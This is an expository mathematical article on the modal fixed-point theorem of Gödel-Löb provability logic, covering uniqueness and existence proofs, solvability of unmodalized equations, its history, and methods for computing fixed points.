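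The argument fails for PA's truth predicates for sentences of limited complexity because the liar sentence for such a predicate is too complex for the predicate to cover. It fails for provability for a different reason. The Gödel sentence G satisfies PA ⊢ G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝), and to get a contradiction we would also need PA ⊢ Prov(⌜G⌝) ↔ G, but PA proves neither direction. If PA proved Prov(⌜G⌝) → G, it would prove G by Löb's theorem, and if it proved G → Prov(⌜G⌝), it would prove ¬G.

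Salehi shows that the semantic version of Tarski's theorem implies a semantic version of the diagonal lemma. Let Ψ(x) be any formula. By Tarski's theorem, ¬Ψ(x) does not define truth, so some sentence θ has a different truth value from ¬Ψ(⌜θ⌝). Then θ has the same truth value as Ψ(⌜θ⌝), so θ ↔ Ψ(⌜θ⌝) is true. Provability logic needs PA to prove this equivalence, and the argument doesn't show that it does.

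Some proofs of Tarski's theorem avoid the diagonal lemma. One that Salehi describes uses Berry's paradox, which concerns the least number not definable in fewer than a given number of words. If arithmetic had a truth predicate, a formula could define the least number that no formula with fewer than k symbols defines. For a suitable k, that formula would itself have fewer than k symbols, which is a contradiction.

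### Three equations

A sentence S is a solution of p ↔ A(p) in PA if PA proves the translated equation with S in place of p. A formula H without p is a solution in GL if GL ⊢ H ↔ A(H). The following equations behave very differently, although they look alike:

| Equation | Modalized in p? | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| p ↔ ¬p | no | none |
| p ↔ p | no | every sentence |
| p ↔ ¬□p | yes | exactly one up to provable equivalence, ¬□⊥ |

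The equation p ↔ ¬p is the liar without a truth predicate, and no consistent theory proves S ↔ ¬S for any sentence S. The equation p ↔ p corresponds to the truth-teller, "This sentence is true". It is a tautology, so every sentence satisfies it.

Kripke models explain the difference. Suppose we have fixed the values of the other sentence letters and settled whether p is true at every world accessible from a world w. This settles the value at w of every boxed part of A(p), so only p's own value at w is still unknown. At w, A(p) therefore reduces to ⊤, ⊥, p or ¬p. If it reduces to ⊤ or ⊥, the equation p ↔ A(p) forces a single value on p. If it reduces to p, both values work, and if it reduces to ¬p, neither does.

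A formula modalized in p has no p outside its boxes, so at worlds of rank 0 it reduces to ⊤ or ⊥, and the equation determines p there. The equation then determines p at the worlds of rank 1, and so on upwards. Van Benthem, in *An Abstract Look at the Fixed-Point Theorem for Provability Logic*, compares this to the recursion theorem of set theory, by which a function is well defined if each of its values depends only on earlier ones. The modal fixed-point theorem further shows that a modal formula without p describes the resulting pattern of values.

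Fitting (1995), in *A Program to Compute Gödel-Löb Fixpoints*, uses the same property in the form of a theorem of GL. If A(p) is modalized in p and q is a new letter, then

GL ⊢ □(p ↔ q) → (A(p) ↔ A(q)).

If A(p) is just p, this becomes □(p ↔ q) → (p ↔ q), which GL does not prove. It fails at any world that has no accessible worlds and where p and q have different truth values.

### Unmodalized formulas with fixed points

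Being modalized is sufficient for a fixed point but not necessary. A trivial example is p ∨ ¬p, which is equivalent to ⊤. A better one is the equation

p ↔ (p ∨ □p).

The equation p ↔ (p ∨ □p) is equivalent to □p → p, so a sentence S solves it in PA exactly when PA ⊢ Prov(⌜S⌝) → S. By Löb's theorem, this holds only if PA proves S. The equation therefore has only the solution ⊤, up to provable equivalence, even though p ∨ □p is not modalized in p.

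Replacing □p with ¬□p gives p ↔ (p ∨ ¬□p), which has many solutions. For any formula B without p, H := B ∨ ¬□B is a solution. Suppose H is false at a world w. Then □B is true at w, so B is true at every world accessible from w, and so is H. Hence □H is true at w, and both sides of the equation are false there. If H is true at w, both sides are true. Conversely, every solution H has this form, since it is equivalent to H ∨ ¬□H. Taking ⊥, ⊤ and □⊥ for B gives the solutions ¬□⊥, ⊤ and □□⊥ → □⊥.

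Van Benthem (2006), in *Modal Frame Correspondences and Fixed-Points*, describes ¬□⊥ as the smallest solution of this equation, meaning the logically strongest, and ⊤ as the greatest. However, ¬□⊥ is only a minimal solution, because no solution is strictly stronger but it does not imply all the others. For example, neither ¬□⊥ nor the solution □□⊥ → □⊥ implies the other, since only ¬□⊥ is true at rank 1 and only □□⊥ → □⊥ is true at rank 0.

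*A Note on Fixed Points in Justification Logics and the Surprise Test Paradox* (2014) calls a formula semi-positive in p if every p outside the boxes is positive, which means that it lies under an even number of negations. (The left side of an implication counts as one negation.) Albert Visser proved that every such formula has a fixed point in GL, which covers both examples. The reduction to four cases suggests why. A semi-positive formula can't reduce to ¬p at any world, so there is always at least one value to choose for p.

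Semi-positive formulas aren't the only ones with fixed points either. Consider

p ↔ (p ↔ □p).

By a truth table, p ↔ (p ↔ □p) is equivalent to □p, so its solutions in GL are the formulas H with GL ⊢ □H. These are exactly the theorems of GL, so ⊤ is the only solution up to provable equivalence. But p ↔ □p is not semi-positive, because it reduces to ¬p at any world where □p is false, and no semi-positive formula can do that. The solution ⊤ avoids this case because □⊤ is true at every world.

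### Is the exact condition an open problem?

Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic*, an entry in a wiki on mathematics and AI alignment, calls it an open problem to find a necessary condition for fixed points to exist, but gives no reference. If the problem is to determine which equations have solutions in GL, logicians solved it in 1990.

The same truth-table trick shows that, for any modal formula B(p), the equation p ↔ (p ↔ B(p)) is equivalent to B(p), so any condition on p can be written as an unmodalized equation. Deciding which equations have solutions therefore means deciding which modal formulas become provable when we replace their letters with suitable formulas. Logicians call this the unification problem.

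Rybakov (1990), in *Logical equations and admissible rules of inference with parameters in modal provability logics*, gave an algorithm that decides whether an equation is solvable in GL and constructs some of its solutions. The equation may contain parameters, which are letters that a solution must leave unchanged. For example, p ↔ (p ↔ q) is equivalent to q, so it has no solution if q is a parameter, but every p solves it if we may replace q with ⊤. Jeřábek (2013), in *Rules with parameters in modal logic I*, gave new proofs of Rybakov's decidability results for a wide class of modal logics.

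If p is the only letter in the equation, there is a simple test. Beklemishev (2024), in *On the unification problem for GLP*, notes that a solvable formula always has a solution without letters, because we can replace any remaining letters with ⊤. The truth of a letterless sentence depends only on rank, so it is enough to look at chains, in which each world sees all the worlds of lower rank. Let k be the number of different subformulas of A(p) that begin with □. Then:

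p ↔ A(p) has a solution in GL if and only if we can assign truth values to p on a chain of k + 2 worlds so that the equation holds at every world.

A solution gives such an assignment. For the converse, suppose we have such an assignment. As we go up the chain, a boxed formula can change from true to false but never back. The chain has k + 1 steps and at most k of these changes, so some step, from rank n to rank n + 1, changes none of the boxed subformulas. We keep the values of p up to rank n and give p the same value at every higher rank as at rank n. The boxed subformulas then never change again, and the equation holds at every rank. Since p's value is constant from rank n upwards, some combination of the formulas □ᵐ⊥ is true at exactly the ranks where p is true, and this combination is a solution.

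For example, p ↔ (□⊥ ∨ ¬p) holds at rank 0 if p is true there, but at rank 1 it reduces to p ↔ ¬p, so it has no solution.

Arbital uses a stronger definition of "fixed point", which requires

GL ⊢ ⊡(p ↔ A(p)) ↔ ⊡(p ↔ H).

In this sense, ⊤ is a fixed point of p ∨ □p but not of p ↔ □p. At a world that sees nothing, the equation p ↔ (p ↔ □p) holds even if p is false, so it does not force p to be true there.

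The existence of fixed points in Arbital's sense is decidable too. The definition implies that

GL ⊢ ⊡(p ↔ A(p)) ∧ ⊡(q ↔ A(q)) → (p ↔ q)

for a new letter q, and an algorithm can check whether this holds. If it does, the interpolation theorem for GL, which Fitting's program implements, supplies a formula H without p or q such that GL ⊢ ⊡(p ↔ A(p)) → (p ↔ H). Any fixed point must be provably equivalent to this H, so it only remains to check whether GL ⊢ H ↔ A(H).

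These procedures decide the question for each formula, but they don't give a condition that is as easy to check by looking at the formula as "modalized in p". Arbital's remark could still be right if it is about an exact condition of that kind.

### Solutions in arithmetic but not in GL

Every solution in GL becomes a solution in PA when we translate it into arithmetic. The converse fails for some unmodalized equations. Let B(p) be the formula

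¬□⊥ → (¬□p ∧ ¬□¬p),

which means that if PA is consistent, it neither proves nor disproves p. As before, we can write this condition as the equation p ↔ (p ↔ B(p)).

The equation has no solution in GL. On a chain of two worlds, the upper world sees only the lower one. Any formula H is either true or false at the lower world, so either □H or □¬H is true at the upper one. But □⊥ is false at the upper world, so B(H) is false there too.

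In PA, a sentence due to J. Barkley Rosser solves the equation. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence R equivalent to "for every proof of R there is a proof of ¬R with a smaller Gödel number." PA proves that if PA is consistent, then it proves neither R nor ¬R. The Gödel sentence G does not solve the equation, because the consistency of PA is not enough to show that PA does not prove ¬G. Rosser's sentence compares the Gödel numbers of proofs, which □ cannot do because it expresses only that a proof exists.

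Beklemishev also gives an exact test for arithmetic. An equation p ↔ A(p) whose only letter is p has a solution in PA if and only if some realization makes ¬□(p ↔ A(p)) false, which means that it assigns to p a sentence for which PA proves the equation. By Solovay's theorem on the always-true formulas, an algorithm can decide whether such a realization exists. When A(p) is modalized in p, a solution always exists in both GL and PA.

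## What does the modal fixed-point theorem say, and why is it true?

The diagonal lemma gives a solution in PA to every equation p ↔ A(p) in which A(p) is modalized in p, but the solution contains a description of its own Gödel number. The modal fixed-point theorem shows that the equation also has a solution that does not refer to itself.

**Modal fixed-point theorem.** If A(p) is modalized in p, there is a formula H without p, using only the other letters of A(p), such that

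GL ⊢ ⊡(p ↔ A(p)) ↔ ⊡(p ↔ H).

Boolos (1994), in *The fixed point theorem*, states that if every occurrence of p in A(p) is within the scope of a □, then there is a formula H, containing only sentence letters of A(p) other than p, such that GL ⊢ ⊡(p ↔ A(p)) ↔ ⊡(p ↔ H). In a Kripke model, ⊡X is true at a world w if X is true at w and at every world that w sees. The theorem turns an equation with p on both sides into an explicit definition of p. If we substitute H for p, the right side becomes ⊡(H ↔ H), which GL proves, so GL ⊢ H ↔ A(H). Conversely, the full theorem follows from this result and the uniqueness of solutions, so an existence proof only has to find an H with this property.

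For the Gödel sentence G, the diagonal lemma gives only PA ⊢ G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝). The modal theorem gives H = ¬□⊥, so PA also proves G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜⊥⌝), whose right side no longer mentions G. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that "self-reference is not really necessary", which is true only up to provable equivalence and only for sentences that we can describe with boxes and connectives. The usual proof of Löb's theorem, on which GL depends, still uses a self-referential sentence.

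### The discovery of the theorem

In *speaking of provability logic*, Smoryński (2012) recalled working in Amsterdam when de Jongh reported that he and Löb had proved uniqueness. Smoryński suggested that the existence of H had to follow from Beth's definability theorem, but de Jongh replied that nobody had proved Beth's theorem for this logic. Smoryński soon proved existence for equations with no letter other than p, then learned that de Jongh had a proof of the full result using Kripke models. Papers then arrived from Siena, where Claudio Bernardi had independently proved uniqueness and the same special case of existence. De Jongh and Sambin each later found a syntactic proof of the full theorem, which derives the result from the axioms of GL without using models.

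Published accounts differ slightly on the dates and order of the results. Visser and Litak (2024), in *Lewis and Brouwer Meet Strong Löb*, date de Jongh's unpublished proofs to 1974, whereas Sambin (2012), in *speaking of provability logic*, gives 1975. Sambin's own proof appeared in 1976. Alberucci and Facchini (2008), in *On Modal µ-Calculus and Gödel-Löb Logic*, place uniqueness after existence, but Smoryński's first-hand account puts uniqueness first, and it is also the easier half to prove.

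### Replacing equivalents inside boxes

The proofs use two facts about substitution.

**Substitution lemma.**

(a) For every formula C(p), GL ⊢ ⊡(p ↔ q) → (C(p) ↔ C(q)).

(b) If A(p) is modalized in p, GL ⊢ □(p ↔ q) → (A(p) ↔ A(q)).

*Proof.* We prove (a) by building up C(p) from its parts. Letters and connectives cause no difficulty. Suppose that C(p) is □D(p) and that (a) holds for D(p). Necessitation and distribution give

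□⊡(p ↔ q) → (□D(p) ↔ □D(q)).

Since GL proves □X → □⊡X for every X, we can weaken the assumption to □(p ↔ q), which is part of ⊡(p ↔ q). This proves (a). For (b), a formula modalized in p is a truth-functional compound of formulas □D(p) and formulas without p. We have just shown that □(p ↔ q) is enough to replace p with q in each □D(p). ∎

Both parts remain true if we put any formulas in place of p and q, because GL is closed under substitution.

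### Uniqueness

**Uniqueness theorem.** If A(p) is modalized in p and q is a new letter, then

GL ⊢ ⊡(p ↔ A(p)) ∧ ⊡(q ↔ A(q)) → (p ↔ q).

*Proof.* Let K be the conjunction (p ↔ A(p)) ∧ (q ↔ A(q)), and let E be p ↔ q. GL proves each of the following:

1. □E → (A(p) ↔ A(q)), by part (b) of the lemma.
2. K → (□E → E), because K lets us replace A(p) with p and A(q) with q.
3. □K → □(□E → E), by necessitation and distribution.
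4. □K → □E, by Löb's axiom.
5. K ∧ □K → E, by lines 2 and 4. ∎

Line 2 shows that two solutions agree if they provably agree, and Löb's axiom removes the assumption that they provably agree. In Kripke models, this corresponds to working upwards through the ranks, since two solutions that agree at every world accessible from w must also agree at w.

Line 4 is itself a uniqueness principle. Visser and Litak find it curious that the usual theorem is line 5, since line 4 looks like the strongest version.

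If H and I are both solutions in GL, then GL proves H ↔ A(H) and I ↔ A(I). By necessitation, GL also proves ⊡(H ↔ A(H)) and ⊡(I ↔ A(I)), so by the theorem GL ⊢ H ↔ I.

Barasz and colleagues derive the same result for sentences of arithmetic, including sentences that don't translate any modal formula. Suppose PA proves both S ↔ A(S) and S′ ↔ A(S′). Here A(S) is the translation of A(p) with S in place of p, and any other letters have the same translation in A(S) and A(S′). Since GL is sound for PA, PA proves the translation of the uniqueness theorem with S for p and S′ for q. By necessitation, PA also proves both assumptions of that implication, so it proves S ↔ S′.

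In particular, the sentence the diagonal lemma constructs is provably equivalent to the translation of H, whichever coding and diagonal construction we use. The result does not cover Rosser's sentence, and Smoryński credits David Guaspari and Robert Solovay with showing that this sentence need not be unique.

### Existence for a single box

The equation p ↔ □B(p) is the simplest case. Here B(p) can be any formula, since the box already covers every p in it.

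**Claim.** □B(⊤) is a fixed point of □B(p).

*Proof.* Let F be □B(⊤). Since F begins with a box, GL proves F → □F, and therefore F → ⊡(F ↔ ⊤). The substitution lemma then gives two theorems of GL:

- F → (□B(F) ↔ □B(⊤))
- F → (B(F) ↔ B(⊤))

Since F is □B(⊤), the first of these yields F → □B(F), which is one direction of the equivalence we want. The second yields B(F) → (F → B(⊤)), which is the same as

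B(F) → (□B(⊤) → B(⊤)).

By necessitation and distribution, □B(F) → □(□B(⊤) → B(⊤)). Löb's axiom then gives □B(F) → □B(⊤), the other direction. ∎

For Henkin's equation p ↔ □p, the claim gives □⊤, which is equivalent to ⊤. For p ↔ □(p → q), it gives □(⊤ → q), which is equivalent to □q.

Replacing p with ⊤ inside the box always works because a boxed formula that is true at a world w is also true at every world w sees. Suppose p ↔ □B(p) holds throughout the model. If □B(p) is true at w, then p is true at every world w sees, so replacing p with ⊤ does not change the truth value of □B(p) at w. If □B(p) is false somewhere, let u be a world of lowest rank where it is false. Then □B(p) is true at every world below u, so p is true at all of them, and □B(⊤) is also false at u. Both formulas are therefore false at every world that sees u. Van Benthem credits de Jongh with isolating this argument in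 the 1980s and extending it to operators other than □.

### Existence in general

Now let A(p) be any formula modalized in p. We can write it as

A(p) = C(□D₁(p), …, □Dₖ(p)),

where C(x₁, …, xₖ) does not contain p and combines x₁, …, xₖ using only truth-functional connectives. To find a fixed point, we treat the values of the k boxes as unknowns and solve the equations

xᵢ ↔ □Dᵢ(C(x₁, …, xₖ)), for i = 1, …, k.

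Each equation has the form xᵢ ↔ □Bᵢ(x₁, …, xₖ), and we can solve any system of this form by eliminating one unknown at a time. If k = 1, the previous claim gives the solution. If k is greater than 1, we first solve the equation for x₁ and treat the other unknowns as ordinary letters. The claim gives the formula

G(x₂, …, xₖ) := □B₁(⊤, x₂, …, xₖ).

We substitute G for x₁ in the remaining k − 1 equations. Their right sides still begin with a box, so by induction these equations have solutions F₂, …, Fₖ. Let F₁ be G(F₂, …, Fₖ). Then F₁, …, Fₖ solve the whole system.

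Now let H := C(F₁, …, Fₖ). Since the F's solve the equations, GL proves Fᵢ ↔ □Dᵢ(H) for each i. Therefore

A(H) = C(□D₁(H), …, □Dₖ(H)) ↔ C(F₁, …, Fₖ) = H,

and H is a fixed point of A(p). It contains no letters except those of A(p) other than p. ∎

When there is only one box, the construction gives H = C(□D(C(⊤))). In the Gödel equation p ↔ ¬□p, C(x) is ¬x and D(p) is p. So C(⊤) is equivalent to ⊥, and H is equivalent to ¬□⊥.

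The full theorem now follows. Since GL ⊢ H ↔ A(H), substituting H for q in the uniqueness theorem gives ⊡(p ↔ A(p)) → (p ↔ H). We can strengthen the conclusion to ⊡(p ↔ H) because ⊡X implies □⊡X. Conversely, ⊡(p ↔ H) lets us replace H with p in H ↔ A(H), which gives ⊡(p ↔ A(p)).

### Reidhaar-Olson's construction

Lisa Reidhaar-Olson, a student of George Boolos, published a proof with a more symmetrical solution. Sambin recalled that her proof follows some of his ideas but uses Kripke models, and that Boolos considered it clearer than the original syntactic proof.

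Her construction also proceeds by induction on the number of boxes. If k = 0, then A contains no p and is its own fixed point. Otherwise, let Aᵢ(p) be the formula that results from putting ⊤ for □Dᵢ(p) in A(p). It has only k − 1 boxed parts that contain p, so by induction it has a fixed point Hᵢ. The fixed point of A(p) is then

H := C(□D₁(H₁), …, □Dₖ(Hₖ)).

To check this, let J be the fixed point of A(p) that we found by elimination. It is enough to show that, for each i, □Dᵢ(J) and □Dᵢ(Hᵢ) are true at the same worlds.

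- Suppose □Dᵢ(J) is true at w. It is then true at every world that w sees, so at w and all those worlds A(J) has the same value as Aᵢ(J). J therefore satisfies the equation p ↔ Aᵢ(p) at these worlds. Hᵢ satisfies it everywhere, so by uniqueness J and Hᵢ agree at these worlds. Hence □Dᵢ(Hᵢ) is true at w.
- Suppose □Dᵢ(Hᵢ) is true at w. By the same reasoning, Aᵢ(Hᵢ) has the same value as A(Hᵢ) at w and every world it sees, so Hᵢ satisfies the equation p ↔ A(p) there. By uniqueness Hᵢ agrees with J at these worlds, and □Dᵢ(J) is true at w.

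We can therefore replace each □Dᵢ(J) in A(J) with □Dᵢ(Hᵢ), which turns A(J) into H. Since GL proves J ↔ A(J), it proves J ↔ H, and H is a fixed point too. ∎

H is A(p) with the p's in the i-th box replaced by Hᵢ. Lindström (2005), in *Note on Some Fixed Point Constructions in Provability Logic*, gave another simple proof and used it to show that Sambin's original algorithm yields a fixed point. Barasz and colleagues point out that Lindström's solutions likewise differ from the original formula only inside boxes. So if every occurrence of another letter q in A(p) lies inside a box, every occurrence of q in H does too. They use this property for agents whose actions depend only on what is provable. If such an agent's defining formula mentions the agent's own action as well as its opponent's actions, they can replace the formula with one that mentions only the opponent's actions, still inside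 boxes.

### Several equations at once

**Simultaneous fixed-point theorem.** Let A₁, …, Aₙ be formulas that are modalized in each of the letters p₁, …, pₙ. Then there are formulas H₁, …, Hₙ without any of these letters such that, for each i,

GL ⊢ Hᵢ ↔ Aᵢ(H₁, …, Hₙ),

and these formulas are unique up to provable equivalence.

*Proof.* We prove existence by induction on n. The case n = 1 is the theorem for one equation. For larger n, we solve the first equation for p₁, treating p₂, …, pₙ as ordinary letters, and substitute the solution H(p₂, …, pₙ) for p₁ in the other equations. Every p₁ in them was inside a box, so every new occurrence of p₂, …, pₙ is inside one too. By induction, the n − 1 remaining equations have solutions H₂, …, Hₙ, and we let H₁ be H(H₂, …, Hₙ).

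For uniqueness, let q₁, …, qₙ be a second set of letters that satisfy the same equations, and let E be the conjunction of all the formulas pᵢ ↔ qᵢ. As before, □E implies that each Aᵢ has the same value for both sets of letters. The equations therefore give □E → E, and Löb's axiom removes the assumption □E. ∎

*On the Provability Logic of HA* (2022) uses the same induction for an intuitionistic version of GL. Arbital's statement requires each Aᵢ to be modalized only in the last letter, pₙ. This must be a slip, because it would allow a system of two equations to include p₁ ↔ ¬p₁, which has no solution. *A primer on provability logic* notes that uniqueness again extends to all solutions in the language of arithmetic.

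Picollo's pair of sentences, A ↔ Prov(⌜B⌝) and B ↔ ¬Prov(⌜A⌝), gives the modal equations p ↔ □q and q ↔ ¬□p. Substituting ¬□p for q in the first gives p ↔ □¬□p, whose fixed point is □¬□⊤, or equivalently □⊥. The second equation then makes q equivalent to ¬□□⊥. So A is provably equivalent to the inconsistency of PA, and B is provably equivalent to the statement that PA does not prove its own inconsistency.

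The theorem requires every letter to be boxed, but a weaker condition is enough. Suppose we draw an arrow from pᵢ to pⱼ whenever pⱼ occurs in Aᵢ outside every box. If the arrows form no cycle, we can repeatedly replace each unboxed pⱼ with Aⱼ until no unboxed occurrences remain. The process must end, because otherwise some chain of arrows would repeat a letter, forming a cycle. The new system has the same solutions as the old one, and the simultaneous theorem applies to it. Therefore, a system has exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence, if every cycle of dependence passes through a box.

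For example, the system

- p ↔ ¬q
- q ↔ □p

passes the test, although q is unboxed in the first equation. Putting □p for q gives p ↔ ¬□p, so p is ¬□⊥ and q is □⊥. If we change the second equation to q ↔ p, the cycle contains no box and the system reduces to p ↔ ¬p. Failing the test does not always rule out a unique solution. The equations p ↔ q and q ↔ (p ∨ □p) fail it, but their only solution is ⊤ for both letters.

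Visser's *Cyclic Henkin Logic* (2021) builds such loops into the syntax, so a formula can lead back to itself instead of containing a letter defined by an equation. The theorem for several equations then follows easily.

### The proof through Beth's theorem

Smoryński's original suggestion leads to a different existence proof. A formula Φ(p) implicitly defines p if it allows p at most one value, meaning that GL ⊢ Φ(p) ∧ Φ(q) → (p ↔ q) for a new letter q. Beth's definability theorem for GL then gives an explicit definition of p, a formula H that uses only the letters of Φ(p) other than p and satisfies GL ⊢ Φ(p) → (p ↔ H).

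Beth's theorem follows from the interpolation theorem, by which a provable implication X → Y always has an intermediate formula that X implies, that implies Y, and that uses only letters common to both. We rearrange the assumption as

Φ(p) ∧ p → (Φ(q) → q)

and let H be an intermediate formula. It contains neither p nor q. Then Φ(p) ∧ p implies H, and H implies Φ(q) → q. Writing p for q in the second implication, we get Φ(p) → (p ↔ H).

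By the uniqueness theorem, ⊡(p ↔ A(p)) implicitly defines p. Beth's theorem therefore gives an H with

GL ⊢ ⊡(p ↔ A(p)) → (p ↔ H).

This tells us that any solution must be H, but not yet that H is a solution. To show that it is, we put A(p) for p throughout:

⊡(A(p) ↔ A(A(p))) → (A(p) ↔ H).

By part (b) of the substitution lemma, □(p ↔ A(p)) implies A(p) ↔ A(A(p)), and since it implies its own provability, it also implies □(A(p) ↔ A(A(p))). Hence □(p ↔ A(p)) → (A(p) ↔ H). Now we put H for p and get

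□(H ↔ A(H)) → (H ↔ A(H)).

By Löb's theorem for GL, it follows that GL ⊢ H ↔ A(H). Fitting's proof ends with the same two moves.

*Constructive Modalities with Provability Smack* (2017) calls the result of this route a non-constructive form of the theorem, because Beth's theorem by itself gives no formula for H. Whether we can get one depends on how we prove interpolation. Fitting's program finds the intermediate formula from a proof of the implication, so it can also calculate H. In work published in 1978, Smoryński derived Beth's theorem from a theorem on joint consistency, while Boolos used interpolation at about the same time. Larisa Maksimova later proved the converse, that Beth's theorem follows from the existence of explicit fixed points, so the two results are closely connected, as Visser and Litak note.

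### Why can modal formulas define the solutions?

Working upwards through the ranks explains why an equation determines a pattern of truth values, but not every pattern is defined by a modal formula. In *Modal Frame Correspondences and Fixed-Points*, van Benthem wrote that the general reason why such formulas exist "seems unknown".

The question came from the modal μ-calculus, which extends modal logic with two operators. For a formula φ(x) in which every x is positive, μx.φ(x) stands for the least fixed point of φ and νx.φ(x) for the greatest. Van Benthem and Visser had each shown that these operators add no expressive power to GL, but their proofs assumed the modal fixed-point theorem, so those proofs could not be used to explain why the theorem is true.

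Alberucci and Facchini avoid this circularity. They use a result about transitive models for formulas in which x occurs only once, negations apply only to letters, and x is positive:

- If x is inside a □, νx.φ(x) is equivalent to φ(φ(⊤)).
- If x is inside a ◇, μx.φ(x) is equivalent to φ(φ(⊥)).

In models of GL, the least and greatest fixed points coincide whenever x is inside a □ or ◇, so one of these formulas always gives the solution. If x occurs several times, one can give each occurrence its own letter and eliminate the letters one by one.

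Two iterations are enough because a boxed formula that is true at a world is also true at every world accessible from it. Suppose that φ(x) is C(□D(x)), with x positive in both C and D. Our earlier construction gives the solution C(□D(C(⊤))), while two iterations from ⊤ give C(□D(C(□D(⊤)))). If □D(C(⊤)) is true at w, then so is □D(⊤), because x is positive in D. □D(⊤) is then also true at every world accessible from w, so we can substitute it for the inner ⊤, and □D(C(□D(⊤))) is true at w as well. If □D(C(⊤)) is false at w, then so is □D(C(□D(⊤))), because replacing ⊤ with something stronger cannot make a false positive formula true. The two boxed formulas therefore agree at every world, so the two solutions are equivalent.

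If x occurs only negatively in α(x), Alberucci and Facchini apply the formula to itself, because x then occurs only positively in α(α(x)). Any solution of x ↔ α(x) also solves x ↔ α(α(x)), and since the second equation has only one solution, the two equations have the same solution. For instance, the Gödel equation is x ↔ ◇¬x. Applying ◇¬x to itself gives ◇¬◇¬x, which is ◇□x, and two iterations from ⊤ give ◇□◇□⊤, which is equivalent to ¬□⊥. If x occurs both positively and negatively, they solve for the positive occurrences first. They prove uniqueness separately, using games in which two players move through the formula and the model. The players reach a world of lower rank each time they return to x, so every game ends.

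These proofs answer van Benthem's question for □ and ◇. His later paper, *An Abstract Look at the Fixed-Point Theorem for Provability Logic*, proves definability for every family of operators that look only at the worlds ahead and share the property of staying true once true. An example of de Jongh's shows what can happen without that property. Let MOST X mean that X is true at more than half of the worlds a given world sees, and take the equation

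p ↔ MOST ¬p

on the natural numbers, where each number sees all the smaller ones. At 0 there are no smaller numbers, so p is false. At 1 the only smaller number makes p false, so p is true. At 2 exactly half of the smaller numbers make p false, so p is false again. Continuing in this way, p is true at exactly the odd numbers. The equation has a unique solution, but no formula built from MOST and the ordinary connectives defines it.

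## How is a fixed point computed?

The existence proofs for the modal fixed-point theorem also give ways to compute the fixed point. We can always find it by substitution, and if p is the only letter in the equation, we can instead fill in a small table of truth values.

### Substitution

When every p in A(p) lies inside a single box, so that A(p) has the form C(□D(p)), the elimination method gives the fixed point

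H = C(□D(C(⊤))).

To calculate it, we put ⊤ for the whole box, which gives C(⊤), and simplify. We then put the result for p inside the original box. Here are five examples:

| Equation | C(x) | D(p) | C(⊤) | D(C(⊤)) | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p ↔ □p | x | p | ⊤ | ⊤ | □⊤, which is ⊤ |
| p ↔ ¬□p | ¬x | p | ⊥ | ⊥ | ¬□⊥ |
| p ↔ □¬p | x | ¬p | ⊤ | ⊥ | □⊥ |
| p ↔ ¬□¬p | ¬x | ¬p | ⊥ | ⊤ | ¬□⊤, which is ⊥ |
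| p ↔ (□p → q) | x → q | p | q | q | □q → q |

Substituting ⊤ for p directly is safe when A(p) begins with a box, because C(⊤) is then ⊤. It can fail otherwise. In the Gödel equation p ↔ ¬□p, it gives ¬□⊤, which is ⊥, and this would wrongly imply that PA refutes the Gödel sentence.

Each solution tells us something about the sentences of arithmetic that satisfy the equation.

- **p ↔ □p.** A sentence equivalent to its own provability is a theorem of PA, as Löb showed.
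- **p ↔ ¬□p.** The Gödel sentence is equivalent to the consistency of PA.
- **p ↔ □¬p.** A sentence equivalent to its own refutability is equivalent to the inconsistency of PA. It is false, but PA does not refute it, since a refutation would amount to a proof that PA is consistent.
- **p ↔ ¬□¬p.** If a sentence S is equivalent to the statement that PA does not refute S, then PA does refute S. This may be surprising, because S seems to make a modest claim, that it is consistent with PA. But PA together with S would then prove its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, PA together with S is inconsistent, so PA refutes S.
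- **p ↔ (□p → q).** Let Q be the arithmetical sentence we choose for q. The solution means that if PA proves Q, then Q holds. This is true for every Q, but by Löb's theorem PA proves it only if PA proves Q. If Q is ⊥, we get the Gödel equation and its solution again.

If A(p) has several boxes, we can use Reidhaar-Olson's construction. For each box, we put ⊤ for that box, solve the simpler equation that remains, and put its solution for p inside the box. Take the equation

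p ↔ (□p → □¬p).

Putting ⊤ for □p leaves p ↔ □¬p, whose solution is □⊥. Putting ⊤ for □¬p leaves p ↔ ⊤, whose solution is ⊤. So the p in the first box becomes □⊥ and the p in the second becomes ⊤. The fixed point is □□⊥ → □¬⊤, or more simply

□□⊥ → □⊥.

We can check this against the last row of the table. PA proves both a sentence and its negation only if it is inconsistent, so □p → □¬p is equivalent to □p → □⊥. The fixed point of □p → q is □q → q, and substituting □⊥ for q gives □□⊥ → □⊥.

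The method also works when the formula contains letters other than p. Alberucci and Facchini solve p ↔ (□(p → q) → □¬p) by iteration, which requires simplifying several long formulas. In Reidhaar-Olson's construction, the two simpler equations have the same solutions as before, □⊥ and ⊤. Substituting these inside the boxes gives □(□⊥ → q) → □⊥, which is also Alberucci and Facchini's answer.

### Truth values by rank

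If p is the only letter in the equation, its value at a world depends only on the world's rank, so we can work out the values on a chain, one rank at a time. At each rank, a boxed formula □B is true if B is true at all lower ranks. The values of the boxes determine the value of A(p), and the equation gives p the same value.

For p ↔ (□p → □¬p), the table is:

| Rank | □p | □¬p | □p → □¬p | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
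| 0 | true | true | true | true |
| 1 | true | false | false | false |
| 2 | false | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | true |

At rank 0 there are no lower ranks, so □p and □¬p are both true. At rank 1 the only lower rank is 0, where p is true, so □p is true and □¬p is false. At rank 2 and above, the lower ranks include rank 0, where p is true, and rank 1, where p is false, so □p and □¬p are both false, and p is true.

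We can turn this pattern into a formula because □ⁿ⊥ is true at exactly the ranks below n, so □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ ∧ ¬□ⁿ⊥ is true only at rank n. Since p is false only at rank 1, the fixed point is ¬(□□⊥ ∧ ¬□⊥), which is equivalent to □□⊥ → □⊥. If p is true at only finitely many ranks, we instead join the formulas for those ranks with "or".

The same kind of table can solve several equations at once, including those that describe programs playing against each other, if it has a column for each unknown. The method does not work for an equation such as p ↔ (□p → q), because q can have different values at worlds of the same rank.

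### Why the values settle

As we saw in the test for which equations have solutions, a boxed formula can change from true to false as the rank increases, but never back. So if A(p) has k different subformulas that begin with □, at least one of the first k + 1 steps up the chain changes none of them. Since p is modalized, these subformulas determine its truth value, so p doesn't change at that step either, and nothing changes at any higher rank.

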